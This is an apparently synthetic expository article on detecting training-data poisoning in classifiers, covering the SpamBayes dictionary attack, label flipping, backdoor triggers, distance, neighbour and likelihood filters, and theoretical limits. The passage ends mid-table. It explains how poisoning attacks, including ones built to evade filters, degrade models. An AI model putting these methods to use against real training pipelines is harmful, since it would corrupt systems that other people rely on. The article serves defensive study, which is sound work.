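# Detecting training data designed to degrade model performance

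## What the attacks do and what a detector must decide

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds examples to the training data or alters existing ones, and the damage appears when other people use the finished model. The simplest form makes the model err more often on ordinary inputs. Security researchers call this availability poisoning, because a spam filter that errs often enough is as useless to its owner as one that has stopped running.

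Most of the research concerns supervised classification, in which a model called a classifier learns to assign labels to inputs. Each example in the training set consists of features, such as the pixels of an image or the words of an email, and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to minimize the training loss, which measures how badly its answers fit the given labels. Developers then run the classifier on a test set of examples it did not train on. The share it gets right is its test accuracy, and the share it gets wrong is its test error. Nothing in this procedure checks that a training label is correct or that an example came from an honest source.

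### The spam-filter attack of 2008

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how little an attacker needs. They studied SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, in a hypothetical organisation that regularly retrains it on incoming mail. Anyone who emails the organisation can therefore add to the training set. In their experiments, the attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and every attack message was labelled "spam" in the training set.

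SpamBayes works word by word. For each word $w$ it computes a raw score

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

where $s_w$ is the share of the training set's spam messages that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the share of its legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 marks a word typical of spam. The filter smooths these scores and combines the most telling ones, at most 150 per message, into a single number between 0 and 1. Up to 0.15 the message counts as legitimate, above 0.9 as spam, and in between as "unsure".

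The dictionary attack consists of emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. Once the filter has been trained on these emails as spam, it gives each of those words a higher spam score. Suppose that half of 10,000 training messages are spam and that an uncommon word occurs in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message. Its raw score is 0.05. Adding 101 attack messages that all contain the word raises its score to 0.83. A common word, found in 500 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages, rises only from 0.04 to 0.19, so the harm comes from the rarer words in ordinary mail.

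Attack messages built from a list of 90,000 frequent words from Usenet discussion groups made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when they amounted to 1% of the training set. Nelson and colleagues concluded that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that point. They also conceded that the 1% figure makes the attack look more efficient than it was, because attack messages making up 2% of the total contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. The poison rate therefore depends on what one counts as an example. It is the share of the training set that consists of poison points, which are examples the attacker added or altered.

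*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, before the work on the SpamBayes spam filter. That attack targeted software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. In 1993, Kearns and Li had already bounded the error that an adversary controlling a given fraction of the training set can cause. The SpamBayes work covered detection as well as the attack, testing a screen that measured how much each message harmed the filter.

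### Neighbouring attacks and honest mistakes

The NIST taxonomy defines an availability attack broadly, as interference with other people's "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. This includes attacks that slow a model down, increase its energy use, or tamper directly with its parameters. Availability poisoning is an availability attack carried out through training data, and NIST describes its typical effect as indiscriminate degradation on all inputs.

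NIST classifies two other uses of poisoned data as integrity violations, in which the model makes errors the attacker has chosen. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few particular inputs. For example, the model might misclassify one stop sign as a speed limit sign but classify other signs correctly. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training examples and gives them a chosen label. The trained model then assigns that label to any input containing the trigger.

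The difference shows up in test accuracy. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained classifiers on 8,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When they gave a random 20% of the images a random wrong label, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. When they stamped a small white square on 20% of the training images and relabelled those images as zero, accuracy barely changed, at 89.80%, but the model classified 98.84% of test images of other digits as zero when they carried the square. Someone monitoring accuracy would notice the flipped labels but miss the backdoor. The study is small and used a single random seed. On a second dataset, of clothing images, one of the linear models did slightly worse with 10% of the labels wrong than with 20%, so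 gaps of a point or less mean little.

Terminology varies between papers. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey whose framework inspired NIST's classification of poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) use the term "indiscriminate" poisoning and describe an availability violation as a denial of service for legitimate users. Nelson and colleagues use "availability" more narrowly, for attacks that make the filter block legitimate mail, and reserve "integrity" for those that let spam through. They also describe an attack meant to stop one expected email, such as a competitor's bid, from reaching the victim, which they call a targeted availability attack. Under NIST's definitions it would be targeted poisoning, and so an integrity violation.

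Wrong labels also arise without an attacker, when annotators make mistakes or forms get mixed up. This is called label noise, and any single one of Khan and Abusager's random flips is indistinguishable from it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that anomaly detectors are well suited to odd points that arise independently, as in natural noise, but an attacker can coordinate all the poison points. Cinà and colleagues report that random flips can do far less damage than the best-chosen ones, although finding the best set exactly is computationally intractable. Random flips are therefore an easier test for a detector than planned ones.

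Whether an attacker exists matters a good deal to someone deciding if a supplier is hostile, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants a cleaner training set, since a wrong label is worth removing whoever put it there.

### What the attacker changes

The simplest attack, label flipping, changes the labels of training examples and leaves their features alone. It requires no knowledge of the model, though Vassilev and colleagues note that doing serious harm may require poisoning a large percentage of the data. That percentage depends on the classifier. In Khan and Abusager's MNIST runs, logistic regression lost 2.4 points of accuracy with 5% of labels flipped, 4.2 points with 10% and 7.1 points with 20%. A random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points. A defender who trains only the more robust kind of model may therefore never see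 a drop in accuracy large enough to reveal that the data are bad.

An attacker with more freedom composes whole examples, choosing both features and labels, and inserts them into the training data. Cinà and colleagues use the term "dirty-label" when the label is wrong for the features. The dictionary emails don't fit this term well. The attacker controlled every word of the body, but the label "spam" was correct because the messages were unwanted mail, so a careful human check of the labels would have passed them all.

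In the remaining type of attack, clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters features slightly and leaves the correct label in place. NIST gives the example of malware classification, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but an outside process, such as anti-virus signatures, assigns the label. Under this restriction, an availability attack requires control of a larger share of the training set, which Cinà and colleagues consider unrealistic for many applications.

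### The attacker's two-level problem

All of these attacks have a common mathematical form. The attacker wants a model with high loss on clean data but does not get to set the model's parameters. The defender sets them, by training, and tries to make the loss low. The attacker can only choose the data that the defender will train on. Cinà and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

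$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{M}, \theta^{\star})$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}, \mathcal{M}, \theta)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean part of the training set. $\mathcal{D}_p$ is the set of examples that the attacker controls, and $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ is that set after the attacker's changes, $\delta$.
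- $\Delta$ is the set of changes open to the attacker. It might, for instance, limit how far any pixel may move.
- $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and $\theta^{\star}$ for the parameters at which training arrives.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, including any penalty that the defender adds to discourage extreme parameters.
- $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of clean validation examples, which stand in for the inputs that the model will meet in use, and $L$ is the loss on them.

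The second line describes ordinary training, which finds the parameters with the lowest training loss on the combined data. The first line describes the attacker's choice among permitted changes, each of which produces a different $\theta^{\star}$ after training. The attacker ultimately cares about test error, but loss is used instead because it is a graded measure, whereas test error only counts mistakes.

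If $x_i$ denotes the features of an example the attacker controls and $y_i$ its correct label, the defender receives $(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i')$, where $\delta_i$ is the attacker's change to the features and $y_i'$ is the label supplied with them. Pure label flipping sets $\delta_i = 0$ and $y_i' \neq y_i$. Clean-label poisoning keeps $y_i' = y_i$ and makes $\delta_i$ small. An attacker who can choose both freely can submit almost any pair the input format allows.

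The formula does not limit the size of $\mathcal{D}_p$, which papers set separately. Koh and colleagues let the attacker add $\epsilon n$ points to $n$ clean ones, so their $\epsilon$ is a fraction of the clean data, and the poisoned fraction of the whole training set is $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. The two figures are nearly equal at $\epsilon = 3\%$, but at $\epsilon = 50\%$ only a third of the training set is poison, so anyone comparing results between papers has to check which figure each one uses.

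Researchers often assume that the attacker knows a lot. Koh and colleagues' attacker sees the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also assumed that the attacker knows the training data. They called this "generally, an unrealistic assumption" but defended it as a way to analyse the worst case. Real attackers may have to work from similar data that they collected themselves. They also need a lot of computation, because evaluating a single candidate $\delta$ exactly means training a model. Cinà and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was still unclear whether availability poisoning could seriously damage deep neural networks under practical conditions.

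The defender, for their part, holds only the union $\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$, with nothing to mark which example belongs to which part.

### Judging points and judging datasets

A defender can try to separate the poison from the clean data. Point-level screening scores each training example for suspiciousness, removes those whose scores pass a threshold, and trains on the rest. NIST and most papers call this data sanitization. It suits a defender who needs this particular dataset and can do without some of it. The threshold is a weak spot because the defender has to choose it, and the right choice depends on how much poison there is. Suppose the defender discards the 50 most suspicious of 1,000 examples. If 100 are poison, at least 50 of those remain even if the scores are perfect, and if none are poison, 50 good examples are lost.

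A dataset-level verdict is a single decision on whether the dataset as a whole is poisoned. It does not identify the bad examples, but it may be all that a data buyer wants before signing a contract, or an engineer before spending time on screening. The NIST taxonomy has no term for it. The closest passage says that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures such as accuracy, but that discovering it during testing or deployment is undesirably late.

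Accuracy can help detect poisoning only if the defender has some expectation of what it should be. In Khan and Abusager's MNIST experiments, a random forest trained on data with 20% wrong labels scored 94.00%, while logistic regression trained on clean data scored 90.05%. A defender who saw only one of these scores could not have told whether the training data was poisoned. They would need a baseline, such as the accuracy of the same model trained on comparable clean data.

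### Counting a detector's errors

Take a training set of 1,000 points, of which 100 are poison. A filter flags 120 points, and 80 of those really are poison.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The false-negative rate is the share of poison points that the filter misses, which is 20 of 100, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean points that it wrongly flags, which is 40 of 900, or 4.4%. Precision is the share of flagged points that are poison, which is 80 of 120, or 67%. Training then uses the remaining 880 points, 20 of them poison, so the poison rate drops from 10% to 2.3%. Whether that is low enough depends on the attack, since the dictionary emails worked at only 1%.

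Precision is the easiest of these figures to misread, because it changes with the poison rate even when the filter's error rates don't. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 points are poison. With the same error rates, the filter catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 44 of the 990 clean points, so precision falls to 15%. On a dataset with no poison, every flag is a false alarm. High precision in a test with 10% or 20% poison is therefore little evidence of how a method would perform on a nearly clean dataset, which may well be the more common case.

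Only someone who knows which points are poison can fill in such a table. Researchers know because they planted the poison. A defender sees only the bottom row, 120 points flagged and 880 kept, and has to rely on error rates measured in experiments on other data.

For dataset-level verdicts, the definitions are the same except that the unit is a dataset. The false-positive rate is the share of clean datasets that the detector flags, the false-negative rate is the share of poisoned datasets that it passes, and precision is the share of flagged datasets that are poisoned. These rates are harder to measure because each dataset yields only one verdict, whereas one experiment on 1,000 points gives hundreds of chances to observe a false positive. A false-positive rate of 5% measured on 20 clean datasets means the detector made one mistake.

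## Filtering by distance and by neighbours' labels

A poison point that closely resembles the clean data will hardly change the model, so an attacker should have to submit something unusual to do damage. The simplest point-level filters rely on this reasoning and look for examples in unusual locations. Each filter gives an example with features $x$ and label $y$ a score $s(x, y)$ and discards it if the score reaches $\tau_y$, the threshold for its class.

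Koh and colleagues set the thresholds to discard a fixed share of each class, such as 5%, so the right share depends on the poison rate, which is unknown.

### Four measures of distance

The most direct score is the distance from an example to the centroid of its class, $\mu_y$, which is the average of all feature vectors with label $y$:

$$s(x,y) = \|x - \mu_y\|_2$$

The examples that remain after filtering lie inside a sphere around their centroid. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calls this the sphere defence. Koh and colleagues call it the L2 defence, after the usual name for straight-line distance.

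Steinhardt and his co-authors also introduced the slab defence, which measures distance in one direction only, along the line that joins the centroids of the positive and negative classes:

$$s(x,y) = \left|(\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top (x - \mu_y)\right|$$

The score is an example's distance from its own class's centroid, measured along the line through the two centroids, multiplied by the distance between them. After filtering, the remaining examples of each class lie between two parallel planes. Displacement perpendicular to this line doesn't affect the score, on the theory that only the direction separating the classes matters for classification.

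The third filter assumes that clean data varies mainly in a few directions. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition (SVD), finds the $k$ directions along which the examples extend furthest. If the columns of $V$ hold those directions, the score is the length of the part of $x$ that lies outside them:

$$s(x,y) = \|(I - VV^\top)\,x\|_2$$

Koh and colleagues choose the smallest $k$ that leaves 5% of the data's total squared length outside the subspace.

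The fourth score is the distance from an example to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, so it is high for isolated points. The experiments use $k = 5$. Neither this score nor the SVD score depends on the example's label.

None of the four requires a clean sample, because the defender can compute the centroids, directions and neighbours from the suspect data. However, the poison then partly determines what counts as normal.

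### A worked example

In a simple example, the clean data are 20 points in the plane. The ten positive points have a first coordinate of 1 or 2 and a second coordinate of −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The ten negative points have the same second coordinates, but a first coordinate of −1 or −2. Each class forms a tall, narrow column, with the positive centroid at (1.5, 0) and the negative centroid at (−1.5, 0). An attacker adds two points labelled positive. Point A is at (1.5, 8), far above the positive column, and point B is at (−1.5, 1), in the middle of the negative column.

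For simplicity, we compute the centroids and the main direction from the clean points alone, and set each threshold just above the highest clean score.

| Filter | Score of A | Score of B | Highest clean score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | 8.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | A |
| Slab | 0 | 9.0 | 1.5 | B |
| SVD, one direction kept | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | neither |
| Distance to fifth neighbour | 6.0 | 2.7 | 3.6 | A |

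The sphere misses B because the positive column is taller than the gap between the classes, so B is closer to the positive centroid than some genuine positive points are. The slab catches B easily but gives A a score of zero, because A has moved only at right angles to the line between the centroids. The SVD filter misses both. These data extend furthest vertically, so the filter keeps the vertical direction and scores points by their horizontal position, which is unremarkable for A and B. Applying the sphere and the slab together, as Steinhardt and colleagues do in their experiments, would catch both points.

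### The neighbours' vote

The most obvious sign that B is poisoned is that the points around it carry the other label. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) turn this into a rule in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. For each example, they find the $k$ nearest other examples and the most common label among them. If the share of neighbours with that label is at least $\eta$, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, they give the example that label. Otherwise it keeps its own. The defender can repeat the pass until no label changes.

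With $k = 5$, four of B's neighbours are negative, so the rule relabels B for any $\eta$ up to 0.8. Three of A's five neighbours are positive, which matches A's label, so the rule keeps A's label however far away A is. With $\eta = 0.5$, the rule relabels none of the 20 clean points.

The rule corrects labels instead of discarding points, so the training set keeps its size, but each mistake adds a wrong label. Mistakes are most likely where the classes overlap. Paudice and his co-authors expect these mistakes to affect both classes about equally and so do little harm. They expect the rule to work best far from the boundary between the classes, where an aggressive attacker would flip labels for maximum effect.

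The tests of the relabelling rule used breast-cancer records, spam, and the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, with a linear classifier trained on only 100 examples at a time. Flipping 20% of the labels, chosen to increase the error, multiplied the average test error by 2.8, 4.5 and 6.0 respectively. After relabelling, the error was close to its level with clean data on the first two datasets and very slightly higher on the digits. With no attack, the rule made the classifier a little worse. The experiments measured the classifier's error, but not how many of the flipped labels the rule found.

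In these main tests $\eta$ was 0.5. With two classes, the more common label always has at least half the votes, so the threshold had no effect and every example took its neighbours' majority label. Raising $\eta$ reduced the number of relabelled points and weakened the protection. Larger values of $k$ worked better under heavy poisoning, while smaller ones worked slightly better with little or none. The best $k$ therefore depends on the poison rate, which the defender doesn't know. Paudice and colleagues chose it by measuring accuracy on a trusted set of 100 examples that the attacker could not tamper with.

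A filter can use a trained model's estimated label probabilities instead of the neighbours' vote. The number of labels the vote overturns can also serve as a rough score for a whole dataset.

### Outlier detectors fitted on trusted data

Trusted data can also do more than help choose a setting. In a second paper, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, fit the filter itself on a trusted set, so that poison cannot influence what counts as normal. The procedure has four steps:

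1. Split the trusted set by label.
2. For each class, fit an outlier detector and compute the score of every trusted example.
3. Set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores, such as the 99th.
4. Discard each untrusted example that scores above the threshold for its label.

The percentile sets the expected false-positive rate. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of clean examples should fail the filter if they resemble the trusted ones. The defender does not have to guess the poison rate.

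They compared five scores. Three were the distances to the fifth-nearest trusted example, to the fifth-nearest within a random sample of 20, and to the nearest within such a sample. The fourth came from a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the trusted data. The fifth was the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours.

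The attacks in the first test maximised damage to a linear classifier without trying to avoid detection. On Spambase, a collection of emails described by word frequencies, adding 20% poison raised the test error from 11.2% to 19.5%. With the first distance score and a 99th-percentile threshold, the error was 11.4% at every poison rate from 0 to 20%, which suggests that the filter removed all the poison. On the digits 1 and 7, the same amount of poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the best filters reduced it to about 7%, still nearly double the clean error.

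The detectors were less effective against flipped labels. With 20% of Spambase labels flipped at random, the error was 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one. Paudice and colleagues see a trade-off, since the attacks that most damaged an unprotected classifier also produced the points that were easiest to detect. Points with randomly flipped labels lie closer to the genuine members of the class they were assigned.

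In both papers, the trusted set had as many examples as the clean training set. A defender with that much verified data could train on it alone. The methods are easier to justify when the trusted sample is much smaller than the data it helps to screen, but these experiments did not test that.

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) used similar screening on images to try to protect military object detectors, models that locate and name objects in a picture, against a different attack. Their filter uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Like the SVD filter, it treats whatever the compressed version fails to capture as suspicious. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary photographs, computed its average error in each small square of a set of clean images, and fitted a normal distribution to those errors. The filter flags a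 new image if the highest average error in any of its squares falls in the upper tail of that distribution, with a suggested cut-off at the 95th percentile or higher.

The cut-off does not give a 5% false-positive rate, because the filter compares the worst of an image's many squares with a distribution of single squares. The main results instead report the probability that a random poisoned image scores above a random clean one, which requires no threshold. This probability was between 0.941 and 0.970 on three datasets. The nearest competing method, TRACE, reached 0.924 and 0.939 on the two datasets for which the comparison has figures.

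The poisoned images in these tests all contained the same coloured patch, 25 pixels wide, which served as a backdoor trigger. The attack also relabels objects in the images it alters, so it hurt performance on clean images too. With 40% of the images poisoned, the F1 score on clean images, which combines precision with the share of objects found, fell from about 94% to between 62% and 77%. However, Liezenga and colleagues built their filter to find the patch, and an attacker who changed only the labels would leave nothing unusual in the images for it to detect.

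### Distance in high dimensions

Two-dimensional examples make distance filters look more effective than they are in high dimensions. If $d$ features vary independently around the class centroid, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a clean point's squared distance from the centroid is a sum of $d$ terms that each average 1. The distance itself is therefore about $\sqrt{d}$, with a standard deviation that stays close to 0.7 however large $d$ becomes.

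With two features, a typical clean point lies about 1.4 from the centroid. Moving it 5 units at right angles to its offset from the centroid takes it to about 5.2, where a distance filter would flag it. With 784 features, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, nearly all clean points lie between 26 and 30 from the centroid. The same move takes a typical point only from 28 to 28.4, well within the normal range, because harmless variation in the other 783 features masks the shift. For a linear classifier that relies on that one direction, the point has still moved the full 5 units.

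The same problem affects distances between neighbours. Two clean points are typically $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, or about 40 in this example, with a spread of only 1, so a point's nearest neighbours are only slightly nearer than the rest and their labels carry less information.

Real data usually pose less of a problem than this, because their features vary together. Neighbouring pixels in a handwritten digit tend to be dark or light at the same time, so the images have far fewer than 784 independent ways to differ. This may be why distance scores still worked on the digits in the experiments of Paudice and colleagues. The local outlier factor, which has to estimate density, had the best results on the 54 features of Spambase and the worst on the digits. Paudice and colleagues attribute the poor results on the digits to the difficulty of estimating density in many dimensions.

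The slab avoids much of the problem by using only one direction. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studied logistic regression that updates after each new example, with filters fitted on clean starting data. It concluded that the slab may be highly effective overall, while a simple limit on the length of the feature vector is mostly weak. In both theory and experiments, filters did well on low-dimensional data with well-separated classes and worse as the dimension rose and the classes moved closer together.

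### A bound on every possible attack

A filter that stops all known attacks may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for a bound on the harm any attack could do. Their defender first applies a fixed filter, which the attacker's data cannot alter, and then trains a linear classifier on what remains. The training set has $n$ clean examples, and the attacker may add up to $\epsilon n$ poisoned examples.

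Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all examples that would pass the filter, and let $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ be the loss of model $\theta$ on one example. For any model, define

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+\; \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

The first term is the model's average loss on the clean data $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the most loss that poison could add if the model stayed fixed and every poison point were at the worst place the filter allows.

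The bound follows in three steps:

1. Pick any model $\theta$ in advance. Whatever the attacker submits, this model's total loss on the clean examples and the surviving poison, divided by $n$, is at most $U(\theta)$.
2. Training finds the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total cannot be higher than that of $\theta$.
3. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean examples alone cannot exceed its total.

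The trained model's average loss on the clean data is therefore at most $U(\theta)$. This holds for every choice of $\theta$, so the defender can search for the model that gives the lowest bound. To certify a dataset, the defender only needs to find one model that fits the clean data well and does not fail badly on anything the filter lets through.

Suppose such a model has an average clean loss of 0.02 and a worst permitted loss of 0.2. With $\epsilon = 0.3$ the bound is $0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.08$. Steinhardt and colleagues used the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y\,\theta^\top x)$ with labels of +1 and −1, which is at least 1 on every misclassified example. An average loss of at most 0.08 therefore means an error rate of at most 8%.

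Turning this into a statement about test error requires two assumptions. First, the dataset must be large enough, and the model constrained enough, for the loss on new inputs to match the loss on the clean training examples. Second, the filter must not discard clean examples that matter, because the calculation treats all of them as still present. The paper's illustrations set thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which makes the second assumption somewhat less plausible. The argument also requires that training find the lowest-loss model, which is realistic for linear classifiers but not guaranteed for neural networks.

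The results were reassuring for two image datasets. One had 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, and the other, Dogfish, had 1,800 images of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features from a neural network. With a combined sphere and slab around the true centroids, and poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the certified error was at most 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish. None of the attacks tested pushed the actual error above 4%.

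On the IMDB film reviews, by contrast, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the test error from 12% to 23% despite the same kind of filter. Each of the 25,000 reviews is represented by which of 89,527 words it contains, and most of those words have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. These irrelevant words enlarge the set of examples that can pass the filter, while the centroids of the two classes stay close together, so the second term of $U(\theta)$ remains large. A large bound does not prove that a dataset is vulnerable, and on the text datasets the bound far exceeded the damage achieved. The rise to 23%, however, came from an actual set of poison points.

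All these figures are for a defender who knows the true centroids, which no real defender does. When Steinhardt and colleagues computed the centroids from the poisoned data, the digits were still safe with up to 5% poison. At 30%, the test error reached 40% on the digits and 22% on Dogfish. Poison points shift the centroids, which turns the slab. In the worked example above, A and B alone would move the positive centroid from (1.5, 0) to (1.25, 0.75).

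The method also has to run on clean data. It is presented as a way to compare filters at the design stage, not as a guarantee that a newly received dataset is safe.

### Attackers who allow for the filter

Koh and colleagues tested realistic filters, which are fitted on clean and poisoned data together. They tested the four distance filters above and a fifth that discards examples with a high training loss. These filters stopped every earlier attack the researchers tried, but attacks that took the filters into account got past all five. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, these attacks raised the error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on the Enron collection of spam and legitimate email, and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews.

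The filters depend on each poison point looking unusual or fitting the trained model badly on its own. An attacker who plans all the points together can choose points that do neither. Success against attackers who ignore the filter, as in most of the results of both Paudice papers, therefore shows only that it stops careless attackers and perhaps honest mistakes.

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization, meaning a larger penalty on extreme parameters, could make poisoning more damaging even though it limits the influence of any one example. This happened because the model became less able to fit the few poison points as exceptions.

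The five filters were purely statistical, so a poison point that passes all of them may still look odd to a person. Checking a sample by hand could therefore reveal poison points that the filters miss, though Koh and colleagues were concerned with datasets too large for anyone to read in full.

### The limit for any method

Some poison will get past any filter that uses only the training data. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied a model of error that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985. Each time the learner requests an example, there is a fixed probability $\eta$ (unrelated to the threshold in the neighbour rule) that an adversary supplies it instead. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the current state of the learning algorithm.

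In this model, no method can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once the error rate $\eta$ reaches

$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* stresses that this holds for any nontrivial learning problem and any number of examples. Equivalently, if a fraction $\eta$ of the training set is poison, no method can guarantee an error below $\eta/(1-\eta)$. This minimum is about 11% when a tenth of the training set is poison, and 25% when a fifth is.

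The argument compares two situations that produce the same training data. Both start with 1,000 clean emails, 100 of which are copies of one newsletter. In the first, the newsletter is spam and its clean copies are labelled spam, but the adversary adds 100 copies labelled legitimate. In the second, the newsletter is legitimate, and the adversary adds 100 copies labelled spam. Either way the defender receives 1,100 emails, with 100 copies of the newsletter under each label. No calculation on these emails can reveal which copies are mislabelled. Whatever the defender decides about the newsletter will be wrong in one of the two situations, and the filter will then misclassify 10% of ordinary mail. The poison rate is 100 in 1,100, or $0.1/1.1$, which is about 9.1%. More data would not help, because the number of poisoned emails would grow in proportion.

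One copy of the newsletter with a verified label would settle the question. The limit applies to methods that use only the suspect data, and trusted examples add information that the adversary cannot imitate.

Koh and colleagues' attack did far more damage than this floor. Adding poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data gives a floor of 3%, but their attack raised the error on the Enron data by 21 percentage points. The comparison is loose because the theory assumes that some rule available to the learner classifies all clean data correctly, which may be false for real email. Still, it suggests that the filters in use fall well short of what is possible in principle.

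The difficulty is partly computing time. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that a learner with unlimited time could check every allowed rule, choose the one that agrees with the most examples, and reduce its error to a small multiple of the poison rate. Fast methods with proven guarantees tolerate much less poison. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* combines repeated outlier removal along the main directions of the data with a method for merging many weak classifiers into a strong one. When an adversary corrupts only labels, this combined method can reach an error of $\varepsilon$ if the noise rate is at most on the order of $\varepsilon^3/\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The clean data must also follow a particular type of well-behaved distribution.

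The adversary in the Kearns and Li model cannot choose which examples to replace. Someone with access to a stored dataset could read all of it first and corrupt the examples that matter most, which theorists call nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues found that this extra power makes essentially no difference to fast algorithms that must work for every possible distribution of inputs. If the distribution is fixed in advance, however, the difference can be arbitrarily large, given a standard assumption from cryptography. For some learning problems, a fast algorithm can tolerate a certain rate of corruption when the corrupted examples are picked at random, but no fast algorithm can tolerate even a hundredth of that rate when the adversary picks them.

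The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms whose output stays the same when someone adds the same input twice with opposite labels. Ignoring such contradictory pairs discards evidence, though it seems a sensible way to treat noise. If the correct rule gives each input a single label, at least one member of every contradictory pair must come from the adversary. In the proof, the algorithm that copes best with randomly placed corruption uses this fact.

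## Rescoring labels with a model trained on the suspect data

Distance filters evaluate an example by its position relative to centroids or neighbours. To find wrong labels, a defender can instead train a classifier on all the suspect data, poison included, and check how much probability it gives to each example's given label. If most of the data is clean, the classifier should have learned roughly the right rule and should give wrong labels low probabilities.

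*Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (Müller and Markert, 2019) used this score to look for accidental labelling errors. Its tool ranks the examples, and a person reviews the most doubtful ones. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) made the method an automatic defence against availability poisoning by computing a cut-off from the scores. The defender needs the suspect dataset and a model to train on it, but doesn't need a trusted set or an estimate of the poison rate.

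### The algorithm

Each of the $N$ examples has a label vector $y_n$, with a 1 for the given class and a 0 for every other class. The trained model returns a vector $y'_n$ of class probabilities. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the model on the full dataset.
2. Run it on the training inputs and compute each example's label likelihood, $l_n = \langle y_n, y'_n \rangle$. This inner product picks out the probability of the given label.
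3. Sort the examples by $l_n$, lowest first.
4. Measure the slope of the sorted curve over a sliding window, and cut the curve where it rises fastest.
5. Discard every example at or below the cut. The discarded share, $\hat{\nu}$, serves as an estimate of the poison rate.
6. Train a new model on the remaining examples, score the whole dataset with it, and repeat until the result settles.

The cut in step 4 is based on an ideal case. A perfect model would give every wrong label a likelihood of 0 and every right label a likelihood of 1, so the sorted curve would jump from 0 to 1 exactly at the poison rate. A real model smooths this jump into a slope, and the steepest part of the slope is the best available estimate of where the jump would be.

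Müller and colleagues ran two passes for their main results. Two passes take far less computation than the screen Nelson and colleagues built for SpamBayes, which has to retrain the filter for every message it tests.

### Ten emails

Suppose a training set has ten emails, two of them mislabelled. The likelihoods below are invented. The cutoff goes at the largest gap between neighbouring scores, which is what the slope rule amounts to with so few points.

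| Email | Given label | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 3 | right | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 4 | right | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 5 | right | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 6 | right | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 7 | right | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 8 | right | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9 | right | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
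| 10 | right | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

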